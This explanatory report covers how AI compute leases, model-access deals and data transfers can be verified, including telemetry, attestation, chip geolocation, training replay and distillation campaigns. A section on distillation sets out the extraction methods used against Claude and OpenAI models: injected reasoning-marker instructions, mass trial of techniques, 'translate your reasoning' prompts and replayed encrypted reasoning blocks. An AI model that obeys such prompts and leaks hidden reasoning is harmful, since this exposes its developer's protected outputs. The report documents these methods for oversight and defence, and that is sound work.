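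Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report suspected training to a regulator. A 3 percent rate can still produce more false alarms than real cases when training is rare. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 leases are used for training and the other 990 only for inference, the provider would wrongly flag about 30. It could watch each flagged customer for longer, which helps if the errors are random but not if an honest customer's software consistently resembles training. The study's largest machines had eight chips, so the same accuracy may not hold for a cluster of 1,000 chips, though communication between chips may make large training jobs easier to recognise.

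These readings also pass through software that the provider controls, so an authority that suspects the provider needs its own measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that an auditor could clamp around a chip's power cable. It detects the magnetic field of the current, and the measurement itself does not require the operator's cooperation. They made 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip's power draw briefly dips.

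Accuracy changed little when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a simpler sensor might be enough. The practical difficulty is that an auditor has to enter the data center and probably stay there. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, a type with its own power cable. In the eight-chip servers common in large clusters, chips draw current through a shared board, so an auditor would have to find another place for the sensor.

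An auditor might monitor a random sample of a customer's 1,000 chips instead of putting sensors on all of them. If the customer trained a model on 100 of the chips and the auditor monitored 30, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent. This assumes that the customer doesn't know which 30 the auditor has chosen and that the sensors are always accurate.

### Usage logs signed by the chip

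A chip could also sign its own readings, which would let an authority check them without relying on the provider's copy. Engineers call a signed statement by hardware about its own state an attestation. A complete usage log would work roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check signatures made with it.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware (its built-in control software) and of the monitoring program.
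3. During the lease, the monitoring program regularly records figures such as operations performed and data exchanged.
4. The chip signs each record together with a new random number from the verifier, so that nobody can submit an old record in its place.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the fingerprint with the approved version and looks for gaps in the log.

A valid log would show that the figures came from a genuine chip running approved software and that nobody had changed them afterwards. The verifier would still need a classifier to identify the job from those figures, and the classifier could be wrong. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, accuracy against a dishonest operator depends on three protections: the operator cannot alter the readings at their source, the chip signs them before they are sent, and nobody can replace the monitoring program.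 The verifier would have to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider, and would need a complete list of the chips.

Nvidia already provides part of such a system for free. Its Fleet Intelligence service runs a program on each server that collects readings on power, temperature, utilisation and network links. Nvidia says the program is read-only and has published the source code so that customers can see what it collects. The chip also signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, which Nvidia's servers compare with the expected values every day or on demand. These checks can show that a chip is genuine and unmodified. Nvidia does not describe the utilisation readings as signed, so the service does not yet provide a signed record of the chip's work. The signed checks work only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, so the service can monitor an H100 but can't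 verify its integrity.

More ambitious designs are further from being ready for use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that some of the mechanisms they propose, particularly those that need modified hardware, are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FlexHEG, a proposed system of secure hardware that would check whether a chip's owner is following agreed rules. By accounting for all the computing on a chip, it could prove that the chip had not performed certain operations. This could be used to verify a claim that a lease involved no training, but the design is still at an early stage.

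### Confidential computing

Some customers want to prevent the provider from seeing their work. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already promise not to look at customers' data unless the customer permits it, the cluster needs maintenance or the law compels them. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier by using a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, to hide code and data from the owner of the machine. The H100 has such an environment, as do data center processors from AMD and Intel.

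The barrier would prevent any check that requires the provider to read the customer's program, but much of the other evidence would remain. The provider would still know how many chips the customer had, how much power they drew and how much data entered and left the cluster. It may lose access to some of the chips' detailed internal counters, since these could reveal the customer's data.

Supporters of verification also point out that the same hardware can attest to limited facts about what happens inside it. For example, a customer and a provider could agree on an inference program that an outside expert has examined and found unable to train a model. The program would load the model, fingerprint its weights at the start and end of the day, and report whether the two fingerprints matched. The hardware would sign the report together with a fingerprint of the program. If the report showed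 a match, the provider would know that the approved program had run and that the model had not changed, without learning anything else about the model.

This reply is sound in principle, but the attestation covers only the work inside the protected environment, so the provider also needs evidence that no chip did other work during the lease. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such techniques in commercial use. They considered proofs about training, including proofs of which data a developer used, less well explored than audits of finished models.

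### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate problem from checking whether known chips are being used for a large training run. This is because a log from 1,000 chips is of little use if 200 of them have been moved out of the building.

A server can check how far away a chip is by timing its reply, because light travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. If the signed reply arrives after three milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply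 from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply shows much less, since a busy network can delay even a nearby signal. The method assumes that the key has stayed in the chip and that the verifier's server is where it should be. It requires little trust in the provider, but it can establish only a maximum distance, which may be too coarse to distinguish two data centers in the same city.

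On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, originally an optional service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The requirement would apparently cover the British company Nscale, but not Oracle's data center on Batam.

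Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, a small fraction of the millions that chipmakers have sold since 2022. It assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia does not appear to have published an error rate. The company has not said when the requirement will apply or exactly how it will verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nor has it disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

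Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. Only the last would necessarily involve signal delay. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

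In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking software on some customers makes the objection less convincing, but without published tests outsiders cannot judge how well the software locates a chip.

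The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so tracking was not yet legally required. If enacted, the Act would cover chips sent abroad but not those that stay in American data centres. It would also do little to verify use, because an unauthorised customer could still use a chip that is in its approved location.

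### Repeating parts of a training run

The most intrusive method is to repeat some of the customer's computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed it in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model developed by DeepMind. His scheme has several steps:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
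2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, code, settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. An inspector collects snapshots from a sample of chips and asks the developer to show which training run produced them.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of that run, starting from one intermediate copy, and checks whether the result matches the next.
5. Authorities track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the scheme.

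Sampling reduces the computing power needed for a check. Suppose the inspector divides a training record into 1,000 equal stretches and repeats 60 chosen at random, using 6 percent of the original computing power. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The inspector has to allow for small differences between the original and repeated results, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals.

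If the stretches match, the inspector has strong evidence that the declared run produced the weights on the chips. This is much more specific than a power reading, which might show that the customer trained a model but not which one. If the customer used the lease only for inference, the inspector would have less to repeat, because the weights should be the same in every snapshot unless the customer has declared a change of model.

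The method is demanding for the developer because someone has to run its code on its data. The inspector could do this in a secure facility, or perhaps inside a trusted execution environment, but either would need rules on who may enter and what information may leave. Later researchers extended the idea to proofs about training data. Heim and colleagues note that one such method, by Choi and others, still requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

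Shavit's scheme also needs firmware that today's chips don't appear to have, and apparently no one has fully tested it on a large commercial cluster. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* concludes that the kind of compute monitoring Shavit proposed is achievable if chips have the necessary protections. But the study classified power and activity readings and did not repeat any training runs, so it is weak evidence for this part of his proposal.

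### Combining methods in layers

A regulator can order a provider to hand over more records, but a government checking a treaty may have to rely on evidence from a rival. Researchers who study such agreements therefore assume that any one method might fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between a mechanism, which performs at least one verification task, and a layer, which is a set of similar mechanisms that together perform all of them. For example, inspecting chips to confirm that nobody has moved them to a secret data center is a mechanism, while a full set of checks built into the chips would be a layer.

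The paper describes six possible layers. Governments could use several at once, so that a failure in one would not leave them without any evidence. If three layers each missed 10 percent of violations, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one violation in a thousand.

It is hard to make these checks independent of each other. Signed logs might fail because an engineer finds a flaw in the chip's security, while an auditor's power sensors might fail because they confuse two kinds of job. But both depend on a complete list of chips. If a data center has a second hall that the verifier doesn't know about, more sensors in the first hall will not help. This is why proposals for verifying use often include chip tracking.

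Al Ramiah and colleagues compare verification to a tax audit, which examines past activity after the taxpayer has filed a return. A compute audit likewise needs a claim specific enough to test. An auditor learns very little from "We use the chips for AI services", but can compare logs with a claim that 1,000 named chips ran only two models between January and June.

### A 1,000-chip lease described as inference only

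Suppose a provider has to confirm that a customer who rented 1,000 H100s for six months used them only for inference. The provider can measure the chips and network but can't read the customer's software. The table shows what the provider could learn.

| Measurement | What would support the claim | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and network layout | Many small groups of chips, each able to run its own copy of a model | A large model may need many linked chips for inference too |
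| Traffic with the internet | Steady queries and answers that rise and fall with users' working hours | Some inference, such as summarising an archive overnight, involves no live users |
| Traffic between servers | No regular exchange of results across the whole cluster | Training on a few servers might not stand out |
| Power and activity of each chip | A classifier finds only inference throughout the lease | Classification errors, and untested accuracy at this scale |
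| Fingerprints of the weights | The same approved models from start to finish | Any work outside the protected environment |
| Location checks | All 1,000 chips are still in the building | Everything about their use |

The provider could also compare the amount of computing with the amount of service. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. If the customer declares that it processed 10¹³ tokens in six months, counting users' questions as well as the answers, this explains:

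(2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the chips' counters show a total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the declaration is plausible. If they show 5 × 10²⁴, the customer has about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to explain. These might come from very long documents, which need extra computing, from internal tests, or from training. The comparison depends on the customer reporting its token count honestly. The provider could check the count roughly against network traffic or, with suitable software, obtain it as an attestation.

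Small training jobs are harder to rule out. A customer that used eight of its 1,000 chips to adapt a model for one day a week would spend about 0.1 percent of its chip-hours on training. This would not show up in total power or computing use, so the provider would need readings from each chip for the whole lease.

Some work combines training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights. The chips may spend most of their time on inference even though the purpose is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as developers use more computing power for inference and find better ways to adapt finished models. A contract would have to specify whether such work counts as inference before the provider could confirm which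 kind of work the customer did.

A claim under the remote access rule's exception for recommender systems would need a further test, because telling training from inference does not show whether the model ranks videos or writes text.

With bills, network records and readings from each chip, the provider could reasonably certify that it had found no sign of large-scale training on these 1,000 chips during the lease. It would need attested software on every chip to say with much confidence that the customer had only run inference. Even that certificate would not show whether the customer had saved the model's answers and used them to train another model on somebody else's chips.

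## Access to models through accounts, resellers and licences

A customer that wants another model's answers can buy them from the model's developer or a reseller without renting any chips, usually paying by the token with no minimum order. An email address and a payment card may be enough to start. Model access is much easier to resell than computing power, because the reseller needs only a program that forwards its customers' queries and returns the answers. Because no equipment crosses a border and no lender has to finance a building for the customer, the kinds of evidence that revealed ByteDance's leases rarely exist, and the seller's logs are often the only record of the deal.

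The sums are also small. If an average exchange (one query and its answer) uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, a hundred million exchanges would cost $2 million, compared with about $110 million for leasing 5,000 H100s for a year. Long programming sessions can use many times more tokens, so an exchange is a much vaguer unit than a chip-hour.

### Accounts, marketplaces, resellers and copies of the weights

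| Arrangement | Who knows the customer's name | Who can see the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The developer | The developer, unless the contract limits what it keeps |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company, and sometimes the developer | Depends on the cloud company's terms with the customer and the developer |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller and the developer, though the developer may not know whose queries they are |
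| Copy of the weights | The developer, if it supplied the copy under a contract | Whoever runs the copy |

When a customer has a direct account, the developer holds their billing details, network addresses and queries in one place. Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their queries. This protects trade secrets but removes much of the evidence of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, lists misuse of such terms as one way state-linked researchers evaded the company's controls.

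Amazon has assured customers of its Bedrock cloud marketplace that model developers cannot see their prompts. The same model may have different protections depending on where a customer buys it. After a distillation campaign in July 2026, OpenAI planned to give copies of its models hosted by partners the same protections as its own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

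Some resellers are routing services that openly offer many developers' models through one account. Others are unauthorised proxies, or "transfer stations", which give people in China access to models that American companies do not sell there. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a ChinaTalk report that Chinese developers could buy Claude tokens for as little as 10 percent of the usual price. An honest reseller would lose money at that price. According to Anthropic, proxies use stolen cards and stolen API credentials, and some save their users' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

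Anthropic describes one account, created with a randomly generated email address, that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. A check of the account holder would have identified at most the reseller.

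Anyone can download openly published weights without making a deal. By contrast, Anthropic gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos models, through a programme called Project Glasswing that eventually covered about 15 countries (Fortune, 2026). In such a programme, the developer knows who its approved customers are before they send their first query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, but many against the models it sells to the general public.

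### Sales to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of working with the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not prohibit American companies from selling to those on it. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026) describes the sales as legal. US rules at the time blocked direct access to a handful of the most advanced models, but there was no general ban on selling model access to companies headquartered in China.

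The American developers set different rules for who could buy access. OpenAI blocked direct access from mainland China but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its safeguards and look for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Google made its AI tools available in Singapore and Hong Kong and prohibited distillation in its usage policies, but conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user. Anthropic barred Chinese companies and the foreign entities they own. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba could therefore be a customer of OpenAI and Google but not of Anthropic, even though the law required the same of all three.

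The sales became public because the Financial Times asked about them and the sellers confirmed them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* adds that, after the newspaper contacted it, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before. OpenAI suspected distillation and had chosen to report it to the US government before the public learned of it.

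The sellers confirmed that the deals existed and who the parties were, but their confirmation does not include the number of tokens, the models, the price or what most of the subsidiaries' staff did with the answers. OpenAI had served the suspended users knowing that they were connected with Alibaba. A better ownership check would therefore not have prevented the problem OpenAI suspected, which depended on what the users did after they had access.

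Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious". Alibaba and Tencent did not answer the Financial Times' questions, and Baidu declined to comment. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, regardless of where they log in. Under a rule like that, every seller would have to find out who owns its corporate customers, including small companies that pay by card.

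### How sellers detect resale and distillation

A reseller or distiller can divide its work among thousands of accounts, much as a developer can divide a training run among several compute providers. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. A per-account usage limit low enough to catch this would also catch most honest customers.

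Sellers therefore look for features that connect accounts. Anthropic found that one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it attributes to Alibaba, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections. Honest users who value their privacy commonly use each of these, but privacy is a much less likely explanation when thousands of accounts share all three and behave alike. When Anthropic banned the group, the traffic quickly moved to a second one, and Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network instead of banning accounts one by one. If it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that do not provide it.

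The queries themselves are the other source of evidence. Many distillers want a model's reasoning trace, the working notes it writes before it answers, because these are more useful for training than the answer alone. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full trace. Anthropic reports several ways in which customers tried to obtain it:

- Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text markers before answering.
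- One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.
- Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

The most elaborate method exploited how APIs handle hidden reasoning. The seller can return the reasoning trace to the customer's software in encrypted form instead of storing it between turns of a conversation, and the software sends it back with the next query. Distillers copied such an encrypted block into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the seller's system decrypted the block for the model.

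OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts of this kind from the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fit an extraction pattern, sent by more than 4,000 users, or about four each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July. OpenAI closed the route that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning, and it now holds back output that appears to expose hidden reasoning.

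Independent researchers have confirmed the weakness. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, describes tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The attack stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. The researchers ran these tests in early July, the same week OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity, so the pattern of a query can identify a technique without showing who used it or why.

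Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share signs of distillation with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This resembles the shared reporting that researchers have proposed for compute providers, except that it is voluntary and the information goes to competitors.

### Anthropic's count of nearly 200 million exchanges

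Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic told leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* summarises the figures in Anthropic's September report as nearly 200 million exchanges.

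| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

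The five figures add up to about 190 million, but they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, although its total was less than a tenth as large, and Anthropic does not say what DeepSeek did during the rest of the summer. Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so it would be wrong to add them.

The exchanges may not all have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of these conversations. In those cases, Moonshot was reselling Claude under its own brand. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help write software for its research.

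The accused companies and the Chinese government reject the accusations or have not answered them. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from changes to its architecture and not from distillation. That statement predates the September reports and leaves open whether Moonshot also collected Claude's answers. China's Commerce Ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about the June claims. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which Anthropic has since accused as well. Tian called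 distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

Anthropic has interests of its own. It competes with the companies it accuses, has pressed the US government for broader export controls on AI software, and was preparing to go public when it published these figures. Only Anthropic has the full logs. In February it gave at least one concrete reason for an attribution: data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to TechInformed. In September it claimed "high confidence" and described the techniques in detail, but said much less about how it had linked each network to a company. Those links need explaining because proxy networks have more than one customer. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it associates with Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

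OpenAI was more cautious in its attribution. It linked a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the operators worked together. It did not disclose how many of the users belonged to that cluster or how often the extraction succeeded. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

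Two other sources support the general picture. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. This advisory is not fully independent, because the agencies may have relied partly on what the sellers told them. Reuters' account in The Business Times is stronger evidence, because it cites people familiar with the Chinese companies' work. One said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next model. Another said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it had become harder to obtain data from Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources are anonymous, but their statements would make little sense if the companies had never relied on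 distillation.

Several Chinese developers therefore probably collected American models' answers on a large scale. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its claims about the exact totals or each company's share.

### Testing which model an API serves

Buyers of model access also have trouble verifying which model answers their queries. Kimi customers who received Claude's answers could not easily tell, and their queries went to a company with which they had no contract. In theory, it is more common for a reseller to cheat in the other direction, by advertising an expensive model and serving a cheaper one or a version with compressed weights.

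Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because models vary their answers. The test then measures how similar any two answers are by counting the characters that match at the same position, and calculates:

difference = (average similarity among the API's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

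If both groups come from the same model, answers are about as similar between groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each group but only 0.24 between them, the result is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain a difference this large, the tester repeats the calculation on many pairs of samples, all from the trusted copy.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting alterations to a model, which included compressed weights, watermarks and additional training. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, one or two of 31 honest services would be expected to show such a difference. A difference does not prove fraud, since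 a provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or made a software mistake.

The unofficial market appears to be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial API services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They audited some of these services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen prompts. About 46 percent of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model. Some researchers may therefore have published results from a different model than they thought they were testing.

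All these methods need something to compare the answers with. For an openly published model, the tester can run the weights. For a closed model such as Claude, the tester can buy answers directly from the developer, but this doesn't work if the developer has changed the model without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle when a provider makes subtle changes or substitutes another model for only some of the queries. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence, but many APIs do not disclose them.

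DeepSeek's alleged practice shows how a provider could pass such a test. Anthropic says DeepSeek checked requests for signs that the customer was using certain programming tools, and relayed only some of those customers' requests to Claude. A tester who sent plain prompts through an ordinary account would have received DeepSeek's own answers and found nothing wrong. To detect the substitution, the tester would have had to send prompts through the same tools as the affected customers. The attested software described for rented chips could also help, if the provider's hardware signed a fingerprint of the model's weights with each answer.

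### What sellers have to record or report

The United States came closest to requiring permission for model deals with the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a related provision extended it to some weights produced abroad. A developer sending a copy of the weights to a data center in a country without an exemption would have needed a licence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had a record of the customer and the destination. The control would not have covered selling access through an API, because that does not transfer the weights.

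Holland & Knight note that the remote access rule removed both the unenforced control on closed model weights and the provision on foreign-produced weights. A developer can now license a closed model's weights to a customer abroad without applying under that control. Even if supplying models to a restricted company pushes a data center over the threshold at which its chips need a licence, that licence covers only the chips, and the model contract goes unrecorded.

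In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to restrict access to particular models by nationality, which Paul Triolo, quoted by Fortune, called the first order of its kind. The Next Web reported in July that the controls on one of these models, Fable, had recently changed, and by September Anthropic was describing Fable as its most capable generally accessible model. The published accounts of the order do not mention any duty for Anthropic to report the customers it accepts.

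American sanctions law includes a general reporting duty, but it applies only to refusals. An American company that rejects a transaction because it would violate sanctions must report the rejection to the Treasury within ten business days. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are not under that kind of sanction, so sales to their subsidiaries would not produce such a report. The cloud identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would not cover these sales either, because it applies to services on which customers run software they choose.

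No specific American duty to report distillation appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and the remote access rule is aimed at chips. PC Gamer reported that the White House promised in April to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate against distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry Chinese developers. Sellers can report suspected distillers to the government, as OpenAI has done, sue them for breach of contract, or close their accounts.

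The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build the models into their own products, but it does not require them to give the Commission a list of those companies. China goes further for services offered to its public. An app that uses an approved generative model through an API must register with the local branch of the internet regulator and tell users which approved model it uses. The regulator counted 105 such registrations in 2024. They form a limited register of model access, which links each buyer to the model it declares but does not record how much it uses. When Moonshot was forwarding an app's queries to Claude, the register would still have listed Kimi as the app's model.

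## Transfers of data

Sellers of computing power and model access can at least measure what they supply, because rented chips stay in a building and queries to a model pass through its developer's servers. A data seller usually can't see what happens to the data after delivery, and because it keeps the original, checking its holdings would not reveal the sale. The copy can also move without leaving a network record, as it did when the Chinese engineers who trained models in Malaysia in 2025 carried their data into the data centers on hard drives.

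Finding a copy of a dataset does not show how the buyer used it. The developer may have tested the data but never trained on it, and may have deleted another dataset that it used to train its latest model.

Data reaches developers in three main ways:

- Licensed training data: a publisher, image library or other rightsholder lets a developer train on its material. Disputes are mostly about whether the developer stayed within the licence.
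- Personal or sensitive records: a data broker, a company that trades in information about people, sells details of their health, finances or movements. Governments worry mainly about who receives them.
- Data passed under another contract: a customer uploads training data to rented servers, or types confidential information into a model. There may be no separate data contract to find, as with the Kimi queries that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude.

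### The US Data Security Program

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program is the most complete existing set of rules for private data deals. It restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026.

Some government-related data falls under the program in any amount, such as records that a seller markets as belonging to military personnel. Other personal data counts only in bulk. The official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, sets these thresholds:

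| Type of data | Covered if it concerns more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as large-scale protein analyses | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

A seller has to add up its deals with the same buyer over the previous 12 months. Data still counts toward the threshold if it is encrypted or the names are removed. But the program excludes data that is lawfully available to the public, as well as expressive works such as publications and films. So a newspaper could presumably license its existing archive to ByteDance without falling under the program.

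The restrictions apply to "covered persons", which include foreign companies based in the six countries, foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by them, and the foreign employees of both. The ownership test resembles the one in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, but it depends on where the owners are based as well as whether they appear on a list.

An American company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person without an exemption or a licence from the department. Other deals that give a covered person access to the data, including employment, supply and investment agreements, are "restricted", which means they can go ahead if the company meets government security requirements. For example, an American app company that stores its users' location data with a Chinese cloud provider would need to meet those requirements. Even these kinds of deals are prohibited if they give a covered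 person access to bulk genomic data.

Selling access to a model can count as selling data. In one of the department's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The sale to the parent is prohibited if the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records, even though the contract does not mention them.

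Companies that make restricted deals must have an independent audit every year and keep records for at least ten years. The records include the type and volume of data, the parties and their owners, the dates and method of transfer, the intended use, and copies of the agreements. With these records, the department could answer all four questions about a deal, at least as the company understands it. It can demand them at any time, but companies do not have to submit them routinely.

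The regular reports cover much less:

- An American company that makes restricted deals involving cloud computing, and is at least 25 percent owned by covered persons or countries of concern, reports once a year, by 1 March.
- A company that rejects an offer to take part in a prohibited data sale reports it within 14 days.
- A company that learns of a suspected breach of a ban on resale also has 14 days to report it.

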